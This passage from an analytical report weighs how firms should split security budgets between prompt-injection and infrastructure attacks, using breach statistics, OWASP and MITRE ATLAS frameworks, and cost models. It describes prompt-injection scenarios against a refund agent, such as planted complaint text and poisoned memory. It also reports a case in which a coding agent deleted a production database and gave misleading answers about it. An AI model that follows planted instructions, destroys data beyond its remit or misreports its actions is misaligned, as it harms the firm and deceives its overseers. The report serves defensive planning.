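The value of a defence depends on how much it lowers the chance of an incident, as well as on the incident's average cost of $5.89 million. Suppose the retailer puts its yearly chance of a prompt-injection breach at 2%, and a new filter would halve it. Even if a breach cost the full $5.89 million, the filter would save only about $59,000 a year on average.

The average also covers only injections that ended in a data breach. The undefended retailer in the earlier example had two harmful takeovers a year. Multiplying those by $5.89 million gives an expected loss of nearly $12 million, although most of the takeovers might lead only to a false refund.

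IBM's researchers say these incidents cost more than others because attacks on a model's behaviour expand the clean-up "beyond technical recovery into trust and governance" (quoted in OODA Loop's *As data breaches grow costlier, ungoverned AI creates new risks*). This is plausible, since a firm can cancel a stolen password, but after a successful injection it may not know which of the assistant's past answers to trust.

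The difference could also come from where the victims were. The average breach in the United States cost $11.5 million, more than twice the global average. If breaches elsewhere averaged $4 million (an invented number), and the share of American firms was 12 percentage points higher among prompt-injection victims than in the full sample, that alone would account for the $900,000 gap between $5.89 million and $4.99 million.

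A single large loss could have a similar effect on the average. Even if a quarter of the 126 organisations had suffered prompt injection, the average would come from only about 32 cases. Twenty-nine incidents averaging $5.4 million and one costing $20 million also average $5.89 million. The $180,000 difference between inversion and prompt injection is therefore no reason to spend more on preventing inversion.

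A rare incident can cost far more than any of these averages. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* describes the 2025 attack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover, which stopped business for five weeks, affected about 5,000 organisations and cost an estimated £1.9 billion. That is more than 400 times the average breach cost that IBM reports. A retailer with one warehouse system should estimate what five weeks without it would cost, because its losses could differ greatly from other firms' average.

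### The base rate for infrastructure attacks

Verizon's report is the better guide to how often attackers use each route. It combines cases from almost 100 contributors, including incident responders, law enforcement agencies and insurers. The latest edition covers more than 22,000 confirmed breaches between November 2024 and October 2025.

For about 20,000 of these, after excluding employees' mistakes and misuse, Verizon compared the ways in which attackers first got in.

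| First way in | Share of breaches |
|---|---|
| Exploiting a software flaw | 31% |
| Phishing | 16% |
| Stolen or abused credentials | 13% |
| Pretexting, such as a fake call from the help desk | 6% |

The 13% understates how much stolen credentials matter, because attackers used them at some point in 39% of the breaches, often after getting in another way. Part of the fall from 22% the year before occurred because Verizon began to list pretexting separately. Without that change, the figure would have been 16%.

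A third party was involved in 48% of all breaches, up from 30%. Verizon defines this broadly, to include both break-ins at a supplier that holds the firm's data or has access to its systems and flaws in software the firm bought. A breach through a bug in a purchased product can count towards both the 31% and the 48%, so the two figures can't be added together. The 48% also doesn't estimate how often suppliers get hacked.

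Firms are slow to close these routes. The median organisation took 43 days to fully patch a flaw that attackers were known to be exploiting, up from 32 the year before. Verizon also found that suppliers took almost eight months to fix half of the weak passwords and excessive permissions in their cloud accounts. A customer that gives a supplier's chatbot broad access to its files should probably assume that the supplier has some accounts with these problems.

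IBM and Verizon disagree about how attackers most often get in. Phishing came first in IBM's study for the fourth year running, according to Alston & Bird, but it was only about half as common as software flaws in Verizon's. The studies cover different periods and define their categories differently. Verizon's sample is far larger, so it is more useful for estimating frequencies, but these also vary by industry. In Verizon's *2026 DBIR Executive Summary* (2026), software flaws account for 20% of breaches in healthcare and 38% in manufacturing.

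Verizon warns that its sample is biased. Breaches that become public are more likely to be included, and ransomware may be overrepresented because criminals advertise their victims. This year's record number of breaches also partly reflects new contributors and bulk collection, so it doesn't measure how fast crime is growing.

In an appendix to the report, the risk expert Tony Martin-Vegue explains why readers shouldn't treat its percentages as probabilities. An attack gets into the data only if it succeeds, somebody notices it, and the details reach a contributor. He suggests starting with the figures for one's own industry and adjusting them with local evidence, such as past incidents, penetration test results and missing controls. In his example, a hospital concludes that its risk is above the industry baseline because it has fallen for phishing twice in 18 months and 28% of its staff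 click on simulated phishing emails.

The retailer can do the same for stolen passwords, but it has no baseline to adjust for planted text. Verizon sorts the targets of attacks into servers, people, user devices, network equipment and storage media, with no category for AI models. A hijacked assistant would probably count as a server, along with thousands of ordinary web and mail servers. The report's chapters on attack methods and targets don't count attacks on AI systems separately. Their AI figures cover attackers who use AI tools and employees who paste company data into chatbots.

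Verizon's definition of a breach requires confirmed disclosure of data to an unauthorized party, so it leaves out some attacks on AI. For example, a thief could run up a large bill on an exposed model server, or trick an agent into paying a false refund, without causing a breach. Verizon records some such events as incidents, but most of its analysis is about breaches.

The data also predate the latest frontier models, according to Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026). Those models have made it easier to find and exploit software flaws, so the 31% figure may now be too low.

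### Software flaws in AI products

Another way to measure the problem is to count known flaws. A security flaw found in a product usually gets a number in a public list called CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures). In *Fault Lines in the AI Ecosystem*, Girnus, Ciancaglini and colleagues at TrendAI, part of the security company Trend Micro, searched 330,239 of these entries for flaws that affect AI systems. They used keywords to find candidates and a language model to check them.

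In 2025, 2,130 AI-related flaws were published, or 4.42% of all flaws published that year. The number grew by 34.6% in a year, about twice as fast as the number of flaws in all software. The total for 2018 to 2025 was 6,086, and some of these flaws belong to more than one group.

| Part of the AI system | Flaws, 2018 to 2025 | Typical problem |
|---|---|---|
| Graphics processors, their drivers and related hardware | 3,127 | Memory errors that give an intruder more access |
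| Machine-learning frameworks | 1,624 | Model files that run hidden code |
| Language-model tools and applications | 1,243 | Code injection, forged server requests |
| Agents | 363 | Weak limits on what an agent may do |
| MCP servers, which connect models to tools | 102 | Injected commands |

Nearly all of these flaws are infrastructure weaknesses. Among the 664 with a technical classification, the most common type was cross-site scripting, an old web bug that lets an attacker run code in a visitor's browser. Even the group labeled "AI model security" includes the software that serves models.

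Girnus and colleagues' figures show more flaws in hardware than in language-model applications in 2025, although they write that application flaws now dominate. They counted 756 application flaws that year. Their forecast of 1,000 to 1,300 hardware flaws in 2026, a rise of 10% to 43%, implies about 909 in 2025. The number of application flaws is growing faster.

The number of published flaws depends heavily on how hard people look for them. Published AI-related flaws rose from 194 in 2020 to 539 in 2021, mainly because Google audited its TensorFlow framework. The audit probably made TensorFlow safer, even though the higher count made it look less safe.

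Most published flaws are never used in a known attack. In February 2026, the US government's list of flaws that attackers have exploited had 1,526 entries, according to Verizon. That is less than 0.5% of the entries in TrendAI's database. If attackers exploited AI-related flaws at the same rate, they would use about ten of the 2,130 from 2025. The real number is likely to be higher because the list includes only attacks that the government knows about, but a firm still shouldn't count every published flaw as a threat.

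Flaw databases are a poor source on model-level weaknesses because each entry names a product, the affected versions and usually a fix. A language model's tendency to follow planted text doesn't fit that format, since every version has it and no update removes it completely. EchoLeak did get an entry, because Microsoft had a faulty link filter to repair in a particular product. The retailer's fraud model accepting a $400 lamp order from a thief would not get one, because the model is private and no other firm could patch it.

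A budget based on the CVE list would therefore go almost entirely to infrastructure, whatever attackers were doing. The list is useful for deciding which servers to patch, but not for deciding how to divide spending between patching servers and testing prompts.

### Insurers and incident databases

Insurance claims have an advantage over surveys because someone usually checks the loss before paying. An insurer can also learn more from years without incidents than a single firm can. A standard rule of thumb estimates the highest plausible rate by dividing three by the period observed. If the retailer has run its assistant for two years and knows of no hijacking, it can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below 1.5 a year. An insurer with 1,000 similar clients and no such claim in a year could put the limit at 0.3% per firm per year.

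Insurance claims include a hijacking only if the client notices it and files a claim. They also leave out uninsured firms, losses below the deductible and anything the policy excludes. If a policy doesn't clearly cover an agent that pays the wrong person, the insurer will have few such claims on file, however often it happens.

Coalition and Cowbell, which sell cyber insurance, contribute to Verizon's data, so if an insurer's claims report agrees with Verizon, some of the same cases may be behind both. Martin-Vegue also suggests reading the questionnaire that comes with a policy. Insurers tend to ask about the weaknesses that have cost them money. A form with ten questions on passwords and backups and none on AI agents' permissions is weak evidence about where past losses came from, but not about where next year's will come from.

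Public databases of AI incidents are easier to search, but they rely largely on news coverage, so they over-represent events that are visible or embarrassing. A chatbot that insults a customer will probably be included, while an assistant that forwards a month of mail without anyone noticing may not be. Apruzzese and colleagues found almost no cases of evasion in such a database, which could mean that criminals rarely evade models or that nobody reports it when they do. These databases are useful for finding scenarios to test, but not for estimating how often incidents occur.

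All of these sources depend on firms detecting attacks, and they probably miss a larger share of model-level attacks than of infrastructure attacks. A ransomware gang announces itself, and a stolen key often leaves a trace in the login records. A successful prompt injection may look like an ordinary request from the assistant, especially if the firm doesn't keep the prompts. Suppose firms detect 80% of infrastructure attacks and 20% of model-level attacks, and they record 80 infrastructure attacks and 10 model-level attacks. The true numbers would be 100 and 50, so model-level attacks would make up 33% of all attacks but only 11% of recorded ones.

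These detection rates are invented, and other biases could make model-level attacks look more common than they are. Companies that sell AI security have an interest in finding AI incidents. A count of "AI attacks" could include the Drift theft only because Drift is a chatbot.

### The claim that 47% of attacks target the model

More precise-looking figures have been circulating since June 2026. *The Attack Layer Nobody Mapped* (2026), a post on a blog about AI tools, gives the following shares of reported AI security incidents.

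| Kind of attack | 2024 | 2026 (estimate) |
|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure and data breach | 68% | 31% |
| Model layer | 18% | 47% |
| Supply chain and training data | 14% | 22% |

Readers can't check these numbers, which, if right, might tempt a firm to spend 47% of its AI security budget on the model. The post attributes them to "composite industry threat data" cited by Advanced Television, a trade publication about broadcasting. It doesn't name the datasets, give the number of incidents, or explain how anyone combined sources that may define an attack differently.

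The categories also overlap. The text counts poisoned training data as a model-layer attack, but the chart puts training data in a separate category, with 22% of the total. Counting all of that 22% as model-level attacks puts them ahead of infrastructure attacks by 69% to 31%, while counting it all as infrastructure, where tampered packages would belong, puts infrastructure ahead by 53% to 47%.

Even if measured perfectly, infrastructure attacks' share of all incidents would be a bad guide to spending. If there were 100 incidents in 2024 and 300 in 2026, infrastructure attacks would have risen from 68 to 93 while their share fell from 68% to 31%. A firm that cut its infrastructure security budget in line with the share would be spending less while the number of attacks grew.

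Shares of incidents also don't measure the size of the losses. If each of 47 model-level incidents cost $10,000 and each of 31 infrastructure incidents cost $500,000, model-level losses would total $470,000 and infrastructure losses $15.5 million. A budget also depends on how much of the loss a defence can prevent. A $5,000 fix that removes half of a small risk may be a better purchase than a $1 million project that removes a tenth of a large one.

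### How far to trust each measure

The table compares these measures with the attempt counts from earlier sections. The confidence ratings are judgements about how well each would work as a budget input.

| Measure | Kind of attack covered | Direction of bias | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21% of breached organisations had an attack on their AI | Both, not separated | Too high as a yearly risk, because all had a breach; too low if firms miss hijacked models | Low as a probability, moderate as a sign that such attacks are no longer rare |
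| 27% of AI incidents began with an API, application or plug-in, and 27% with a cloud misconfiguration | Mostly infrastructure | Too high for infrastructure if planted text came through a plug-in | Low |
| $5.89 million per prompt-injection breach, $6.07 million per inversion breach | Model-level | Too high for small firms and for attacks that expose no data | Low |
| 31% of breaches began with a software flaw | Infrastructure | Favours attacks that somebody notices and reports; may be too low for late 2026 | Fairly high as a share of known breaches |
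| 48% of breaches involved a third party | Mostly infrastructure | Too high as a measure of break-ins at suppliers | Moderate |
| 2,130 AI-related software flaws in 2025 | Almost entirely infrastructure | Misses most model-level weaknesses; rises when researchers look harder | High as a count, low as a measure of attacks |
| Insurers' claims | Both, if the policy covers them | Too low, because of exclusions, deductibles and unnoticed attacks | Moderate for ordinary breaches, low for model-level attacks |
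| Public databases of AI incidents | Both | Favours visible and newsworthy cases | Low for frequency, useful for scenarios |
| Requests to decoy model servers | Infrastructure | Far too high as a measure of losses, because many requests are harmless | High that strangers will find an open server |
| Detections of planted text | Model-level | Too high where detectors raise false alarms; too low for private channels and new wording | Low |
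| 47% of AI incidents at the model layer, 31% in infrastructure | Both | Unknown | Very low |

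## What security frameworks advise and what companies buy

A security manager who can't find reliable figures for attacks on AI can still consult security frameworks, which are organised lists of the risks, attacks or defences that concern experts. They are useful for finding things a firm has overlooked. But none of the main frameworks estimates what an attack would cost, and hardly any use data on how often attacks happen, so they are a weak basis for a budget.

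### OWASP's list for language-model applications

The best-known list comes from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation that became known for its list of the ten worst risks in web software. In August 2026 it published the third edition of its list for applications that use large language models.

In earlier editions, practitioners ranked the risks by judgement alone. This time the project's leaders also compared the practitioners' vote with real incidents. According to ReversingLabs, a software security company, the leaders collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of harm involving AI, then used classifiers to sort the 6,639 with enough detail. The vote counted for three-quarters of the result and the incidents for a quarter, because the leaders didn't want one noisy year of data to override the vote.

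*OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a post by another security vendor, Invicti, gives the full order. The last column of the table shows the result of applying the first-way-in rule.

| 2026 | 2025 | Risk | Kind of attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Prompt injection | Model-level |
| 2 | 2 | Sensitive information disclosure | Either, or an accident |
| 3 | 6 | Excessive agency (the model can do more than its job needs) | Either |
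| 4 | 3 | Supply chain | Mostly infrastructure |
| 5 | 4 | Data and model poisoning | Either |
| 6 | 10 | Unbounded consumption (no limit on computing or cost) | Either |
| 7 | 9 | Misinformation | Usually no attacker |
| 8 | 7 | Hidden context exposure (leaks of instructions and tool descriptions) | Model-level |
| 9 | 8 | Vector and embedding weaknesses (flaws in the index a model searches for documents) | Either |
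| 10 | 5 | Improper output handling (other software trusts the model's text) | Mostly model-level |

Half of the entries can begin either way, so a firm can't divide its budget by counting them. Misinformation usually isn't an attack. The practitioners ranked it near the bottom, although it ranks near the top by incidents. Mend.io's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026*, also from a vendor, attributes the gap to failures in which the model was wrong and something downstream relied on its output. In Invicti's example, a coding assistant reports a critical flaw that doesn't exist and an engineer spends three hours looking for it. Neither a prompt filter nor a stronger login would have prevented the cost of those hours.

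The list also has no entry for theft of the weights file, which may be a frontier developer's most expensive risk. Model theft lost its separate entry in 2025, and the entry on unbounded consumption now covers copying a model through queries. A frontier developer would do better to start from RAND's security levels.

### What first place is worth

Prompt injection has come first in all three editions. A budget holder could easily conclude that it should have first call on the money.

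The incident data don't support that conclusion. Prompt injection would have missed OWASP's top ten if the ranking had been based on incidents alone, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. OWASP's explanation is that "Teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database." Invicti goes further and treats the low count as a sign that the defences are working.

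They may be partly right, but the low count could also be due to gaps in vulnerability databases, the difficulty of noticing a hijacked assistant, or criminals not having tried very hard yet. OWASP's explanation is also hard to test, because any count is consistent with a serious risk if a low one can be credited to teams' hard work against it. Testing it would require comparing firms that defend against injection with similar firms that don't.

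Prompt injection's first place also depends on how OWASP combined its two sources, and another reasonable method could have produced a different winner. Prompt injection came first in the vote and eleventh at best among the incidents, so a weighted average of its ranks would be at least 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11 = 3.5. If sensitive information disclosure came second in both, its average would be 2 and it would take first place. OWASP presumably used something other than plain ranks, such as the size of the lead in the vote, which is also reasonable.

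Even if prompt injection is the largest risk, spending the next dollar elsewhere may reduce risk more. If mature teams already spend heavily on prompt injection, as OWASP believes, they have probably bought the cheap defences. Capping what each agent can spend on computing, for example, addresses only the sixth risk, but it might take an afternoon to set up.

Improper output handling is an even better example. It fell to tenth place, although its entry now covers programs that automatically load outside images or links in a model's answer. EchoLeak exploited this weakness, so a small fix for the last risk on the list would have stopped it, even without any progress on the first.

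OWASP advises developers to assume that the model will be fooled and to limit what it can do when that happens. It doesn't recommend spending the most on making the model harder to fool. The main remedy for the first risk is therefore also the remedy for the third, excessive agency, and it is a shared control. Dave Hayes of FusionAuth told ReversingLabs that he would spend less on hardening the model's inputs and more on limiting what its agents can reach. Hayes is recommending the kind of product FusionAuth sells, identity software, but the tests of permission limits by Alhindi and by Kim and colleagues also support this approach.

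Larry Maccherone, founder of the software company Lumenize, worries that firms will take this advice too far. He argues that an agent with little freedom can't find and repair its own security gaps, and that firms should invest in noticing failures quickly rather than in more approval steps. His argument is fair for an agent that maintains software, where someone can undo a bad change, but less convincing for an agent that issues refunds, because the money has gone by the time the retailer notices the failure.

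### The separate list for agents

OWASP published a different top ten for agents in December 2025. SecurityInfoWatch's *OWASP Releases First Top 10 List Targeting Security Risks* (2025) reports that the list took more than a year of research and had over 100 contributors. Outside experts, including staff of NIST, Microsoft and AWS, reviewed the list.

The risks, in order, are goal hijacking, tool misuse, identity and privilege abuse, supply-chain weaknesses, unexpected code execution, memory poisoning, insecure communication between agents, cascading failures, exploitation of people's trust in agents, and rogue agents. The agent list covers more infrastructure risks than the application list does, because identity, supply chains and communication between agents largely involve accounts, packages and networks.

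*OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, the announcement by the list's leaders, Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025), says "These are not theoretical risks" and names a case for six of the ten, but the cases vary widely. EchoLeak was a demonstration by researchers, Amazon Q was a real attack, and neither led to confirmed harm. In the Replit case, which illustrates rogue agents, there was no attacker. *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026) describes how a coding agent invented a maintenance task, deleted a production database and then gave misleading answers about it. These cases are good reasons to check for each weakness, but they don't show that goal hijacking costs firms more than rogue agents do.

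### MITRE ATLAS

MITRE, an American non-profit that does research for the government, maintains ATLAS, a public catalogue of the techniques attackers use against AI systems. It is modelled on ATT&CK, MITRE's widely used catalogue of ordinary cyberattacks. ATLAS groups techniques under tactics, which are the attacker's goals at each stage, such as getting in or stealing data, and also lists defences and case studies.

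ATLAS doesn't rank techniques by danger. Its closest equivalent to a likelihood rating is the maturity label introduced in MITRE's *Updates* (2025). A "feasible" technique has worked in research, a "demonstrated" one has worked in a realistic exercise, and a "realized" one has appeared in a real attack. Cunningham and Dotter explain in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (2026) that users can now filter the catalogue by maturity to set priorities.

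A firm with little money could sensibly start with the techniques labeled "realized". But the label covers both a technique that a criminal used once and one that a gang uses every day. A feasible technique can also quickly become a realized one when an attacker has an AI model to help write the code.

The size of the catalogue is no guide to risk either. In the autumn of 2025 it grew from 66 techniques to 84 within about two months, according to figures from MITRE and Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained*. It grew because MITRE was adding techniques for agents, many of them with the help of Zenity, a company that sells security for agents. Attacks didn't necessarily become more common. MITRE now updates ATLAS monthly, so a firm that bases its budget on the number of entries would have to keep changing it for no good reason.

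### One refund agent in two frameworks

Suppose the furniture retailer's assistant reads complaints, looks up orders and issues refunds. It also keeps notes on repeat customers and accesses the refund system through an outside supplier's connector.

With OWASP's agent list, the retailer can go down the ten risks and ask whether each applies.

- A complaint may contain hidden instructions (goal hijacking), which make the assistant pay the wrong person with a perfectly legitimate tool (tool misuse).
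- The assistant's key may open more than the refund system (identity and privilege abuse).
- The supplier may ship a tampered connector (supply chain).
- A planted note that a customer is "approved for full refunds" may still be there next month (memory poisoning).
- A clerk may approve a false refund because the assistant reports that it has checked the policy (exploitation of trust).
- The assistant may go wrong without any attacker (rogue agents).

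The retailer can rule out the other three risks because its assistant can't run code and has no other agents to communicate with or pass errors to. For the remaining risks, Sotiropoulos recommends narrow tool permissions, keys tied to a single task, approval of individual actions, fixed versions of outside components, and checks on anything that enters the agent's memory.

With ATLAS, the retailer starts with an attacker and traces each step of the attack. One thief hides an instruction in a complaint, the model follows it, and the assistant calls the refund tool, which pays the thief. Another steals the assistant's key and calls the refund system directly. A third plants a note in the assistant's memory and returns for the money a month later. MITRE (2026) mapped attacks against OpenClaw, the agent that the Cline attacker installed on people's machines, in a similar way to find "chokepoint"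 techniques that attackers rely on. The retailer's chokepoint is the request to the refund system, because all three attacks require one.

Both frameworks therefore support spending on limits in the refund system before buying a better complaint filter, which wouldn't stop the thief with the key.

OWASP's list and ATLAS differ on how to spend the rest of the money. OWASP's list would lead the retailer to train its clerks and plan for an assistant that fails on its own. ATLAS doesn't cover such failures, because it catalogues what adversaries do. ATLAS is better for planning tests, because it breaks an attack into steps that a tester can carry out one at a time. MITRE's team has also written scripts, which it plans to release, that rehearse a prompt injection against a company's chatbot. The retailer could use them to find out whether anyone notices the attack, which it can't learn from a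 list of risks.

Neither framework helps the retailer decide whether to cap refunds at $50 or $500. To set the cap, the retailer needs its own records of the refunds customers usually request and how much fraud it already has.

### NIST's unfinished guidance

NIST has finished only one of its three relevant projects, a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning called AI 100-2, which it released in March 2025. The taxonomy sorts attacks on predictive and generative models by the attacker's goal, access and knowledge, and is almost entirely about model-level attacks. According to Abaya, a consultant, it helps determine which of NIST's general security controls should have priority for AI systems. However, it doesn't rank attacks or estimate their likelihood or cost.

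The second project is the Cyber SI Profile, formerly the Cyber AI Profile. Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2025) published a preliminary draft in December 2025 and took comments until the end of January. NIST then held three working sessions in April and May 2026, and says it is still reviewing comments. The draft proposes one of three priority levels for each security outcome in NIST's general cybersecurity framework. These levels make it closer to a spending order than a plain list, but it has no prices. Only the draft's advice on securing AI systems is relevant to dividing a budget between model and infrastructure.

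The third project may become the most useful to a buyer. NIST's SP 800-53 catalogue contains over a thousand security controls, and an overlay is a selection of them for a particular situation. *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* lists five planned overlays, for generative assistants, predictive models, single agents, groups of agents and AI developers. A retailer could in principle price each control in the single-agent overlay.

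NIST had hoped to issue the first public draft of its overlays early in the 2026 fiscal year, which began in October 2025. As of October 20, 2026, the latest draft on the project's page was an annotated outline from January, and it covered predictive models. The retailer's fraud detector, which is a predictive model, may well get an official list of controls before its refund agent does, even though only the agent can send money to strangers. NIST intends the overlays to work alongside a firm's existing risk programme, and firms may adopt as many or as few of the suggestions as they like. The retailer would still have to estimate how likely each attack is and how much it would cost.

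### Google and ETSI

Google's Secure AI Framework is most useful for deciding what not to buy, because its risk map shows who can control each risk. For example, a firm that rents its model doesn't need to pay for protection against poisoning of the original training data. The map covers attacks on both the model and the infrastructure but doesn't rank them. Google sells models, cloud services and security products, so it has an interest in how security duties are divided between suppliers and customers.

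ETSI, a European standards body, published TS 104 223 in 2025, based on a British government code of practice. The standard sets out 13 principles for securing an AI system from design to disposal, with detailed provisions under each. The provisions cover prompts and training data as well as infrastructure and suppliers. Some are mandatory and others are recommended, but ETSI doesn't rank the principles by risk. A firm that has promised its customers to follow the standard has to meet all the mandatory provisions, so it mainly has to decide how to meet them cheaply.

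| Framework | What sets the order | Attacks it stresses | Nearest thing to likelihood, impact or cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| OWASP, applications | Vote (75%) and incidents (25%) | Both, mostly through the model | Number of recorded incidents |
| OWASP, agents | Expert judgement and incidents | Both | Example incidents |
| MITRE ATLAS | No ranking | Both, mostly through the model | Whether anyone has used the technique |
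| NIST AI 100-2 | No ranking | Model-level | None |
| NIST Cyber SI Profile (draft) | Three priority levels | Both, and attackers who use AI | The priority levels |
| NIST overlays (outline) | Not yet settled | Both | Left to the firm |
| Google's framework | No ranking | Both | None |
| ETSI TS 104 223 | Mandatory or recommended | Both | The firm's own threat assessment |

Agreement between the frameworks is weaker evidence than it looks, because some of the same people worked on several of them. Zenity helped MITRE with its agent techniques, and its chief technology officer, Michael Bargury, was on the review board for OWASP's agent list with Apostol Vassilev, who leads NIST's work on adversarial AI. Marissa Dotter of MITRE co-wrote NIST's draft profile, and John Sotiropoulos, who led OWASP's agent list, wrote a guide that became part of ETSI's work. The overlap saves firms from dealing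 with eight incompatible vocabularies, but if these experts share a blind spot, all of the frameworks may have it.

Many contributors also earn a living from AI security. Steve Wilson, who founded OWASP's application list, works for the security company Exabeam, and OWASP (2026) announced four new industry sponsors along with the new edition. Bargury said in the same announcement that the rise of excessive agency "tells enterprises where to start", and Zenity sells products for that problem. He may still be right, since people who work on a problem every day tend to know the most about it, but they are also unlikely to conclude that it deserves less money.

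### What the new money buys

Companies' budgets follow none of these lists closely. The research firm IANS and the recruiter Artico Search surveyed 500 American security executives in 2026. *AI the Top Priority for New Spend as Cyber Budgets Flatline* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that the median budget didn't grow, and that 55% of respondents had kept their budgets flat or cut them. *AI is now leading driver of new cybersecurity spending* (Jones, 2026) reports from the same survey that overall spending rose by 5%. Both figures can be right if a minority of firms raised their budgets a lot. Among venture-backed companies, 71% increased their budgets, most often by more than 10%.

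AI was the most popular use for additional money, named by 69% of the executives, followed by the automation of security operations (51%) and improvements to identity and access management (39%). These shares add up to 159%, so the executives could evidently choose more than one use. The figures don't measure how much each executive plans to spend, so one who plans to spend $5,000 on AI counts as much as one who plans to spend $5 million.

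The 69% can't be read as the share of firms paying to secure their own AI systems, because it doesn't separate that spending from spending on AI tools for the security team. Jones gives two specific areas of AI-related spending, automated security operations and identity management. Automation mostly means AI tools for the security team, such as a product that sorts alerts. Identity management could be either. Separate accounts for each of the retailer's agents would protect its AI systems, while an AI feature that spots odd employee logins would help with general security.

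The sums may also be small. Software's share of security budgets rose from 29% to 35% in a year. IANS puts the typical security budget of a company with revenue of $100 million or less at about $1 million. If such a company kept its budget flat and matched these averages, it would have spent $60,000 more on all software. That increase would have to cover price rises on old products and any new AI tools before anything was left for prompt filters or agent permissions.

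Large companies may spend more. The Information's *AI Threats Are Reshaping Where Companies Spend Their Cybersecurity Budgets* reports that their buyers have significantly raised planned spending on systems that monitor how employees use AI and on AI models that detect vulnerabilities. Monitoring can catch an employee who pastes customer records into a chatbot, but it may miss a planted email that hijacks an assistant. Vulnerability detection uses AI for security work rather than protecting AI itself, although it may find holes in the servers around a model. If firms buy mainly these two things, they will be better protected against infrastructure attacks than against attacks on the model.

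A breach doesn't reliably change this. In the 2025 edition of IBM's study, 49% of breached organisations planned to invest more in security afterwards, down from 63% a year earlier. Fewer than half of those, or less than a quarter of all breached organisations, planned to focus on AI-driven security. That term means security products that use AI, which IBM sells, so even these organisations weren't necessarily planning to protect their own models and agents.

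### Paying for security out of the old budget

Chris Schueler, chief executive of the security provider Cyderes, said that none of the security chiefs he had asked in three months reported any additional budget to secure AI (Alspach, 2026, *Cyderes CEO*). He called this the scariest thing he had ever seen.

Schueler's remark is compatible with the IANS survey, since a firm can spend new money on AI tools and none on securing AI. But it is weak evidence. He didn't say how many people he asked. If he asked ten randomly chosen security chiefs and all said no, the true share with extra money could still be as high as about 26%. If he asked a hundred, the limit would be about 3%. His sample wasn't random either, and a security chief who is talking to a supplier has a good reason to say there is no extra money. Cyderes would benefit if companies decided they were spending too little.

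Gary Brickhouse, security chief of GuidePoint, another company that sells security services, expects AI security budgets to rise in 2027. He argues in *Bigger AI Security Budgets Should Be Coming In 2027* (Alspach, 2026) that executives are still working out what AI is worth to the business, and that security teams are meanwhile focusing on preventing the worst outcomes. Focusing on the worst outcomes is a sensible way to use a small budget. His forecast is harder to judge because his firm would gain if customers believed it.

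A firm may be protecting its AI even if its budget has no line for AI security. If the retailer's engineers spend a week restricting what the refund agent can do, the cost probably appears under software development. The general security budget pays for better key storage, and the price of the model includes the supplier's work against prompt injection. The more a firm relies on shared controls, the less of its spending is labelled "AI security". A firm that buys a product labelled "AI security" may look better protected than it is.

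Schueler wants companies to set aside part of every major AI investment for security. This would at least show the cost to whoever approves the project. But a fixed percentage would be a poor rule. A refund agent that costs $20,000 to build can pay money to strangers, while a $1 million forecasting system that only reads stock records gives an attacker much less to take.

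## Calculating how to divide the budget

To divide its security budget well, a firm has to estimate its yearly loss from each kind of attack and how much each defence would reduce that loss. Setting aside a fixed percentage for security doesn't account for how much loss each dollar prevents. The examples below use invented numbers because the real loss data is too poor to supply most of these estimates.

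### Estimating losses as ranges

Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR) is a common method for breaking a loss estimate into parts that are easier to judge. The FAIR Institute's *FAIR Cyber Risk Management Framework* (2025) divides risk into how often a loss happens and how much it costs. Frequency depends on how often attackers try and how susceptible the firm is. Cost includes primary losses, such as stolen money, and secondary losses, such as resulting lawsuits.

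FAIR's inputs are usually ranges. For serious prompt injection, the furniture retailer's middle estimates might be 200 hostile emails a year, a 1-in-4,000 chance that each one causes a serious loss, and a cost of $2.8 million when that happens. Multiplying these gives $140,000 a year. But the retailer is only 90% sure that each estimate is within a factor of four of the true value.

A Monte Carlo simulation estimates the effect of this uncertainty by picking a random value for each input from its range, multiplying the three, and repeating this thousands of times. If the inputs are independent and lognormally distributed, which allows for a few very high values, 90% of the results fall between about $13,000 and $1.5 million. Their average is about $400,000, nearly three times the figure from the middle estimates, because the high values raise the average more than the low ones reduce it.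 A firm that multiplies its best guesses will therefore tend to underestimate its expected loss.

The simulation can't make its inputs more accurate. Rohan Amin, quoted in *Modelling cyber risk* as JP Morgan's chief information security officer, called estimates of the loss from a particular cyber event "at best, a guess". *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) applies a calculation like FAIR's to dangerous uses of AI, but requires the probability that a whole chain of events succeeds, much like the chain calculation for hijacked agents. Guessing the probability of each step separately at least shows which step most affects the result.

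### How much to spend on one risk

Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, worked out how much a firm should spend to protect one set of information. An attack succeeds with probability *v*. The potential loss *L* is the cost of a breach multiplied by the chance that anyone attacks, so if an attack is certain, *L* is just the cost. After the firm spends *z* dollars on extra security, the probability of success falls to

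v ÷ (αz + 1)^β

Here α and β measure how effectively spending reduces the probability. If β is 1 and α is 0.00001 per dollar, the first $100,000 halves the probability, but the next $100,000 only reduces it to a third of its original value.

The firm wants the lowest total of spending and remaining expected loss:

z + vL ÷ (αz + 1)^β

At the lowest point, one more dollar of spending saves exactly one dollar of loss, so the derivative is zero:

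1 − αβvL ÷ (αz + 1)^(β + 1) = 0

Solving for *z* gives the best level of spending:

z* = ((vαβL)^(1/(β + 1)) − 1) ÷ α

For *v* = 10% and *L* = $5 million, this is (√5 − 1) ÷ 0.00001, or about $123,600. The breach probability falls to 4.5%, and the expected loss falls from $500,000 to about $223,600. After paying for the security, the firm is about $152,800 better off.

If αβ*vL* is 1 or less, the firm should spend nothing extra. With these values of α and β, that happens whenever the expected loss is $100,000 or less.

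α is hard to measure, but moderate errors in it don't change the best spending much. The best spending falls to about $108,100 if α doubles and to about $116,200 if it halves. If the money works only a tenth as well, however, the firm should spend nothing.

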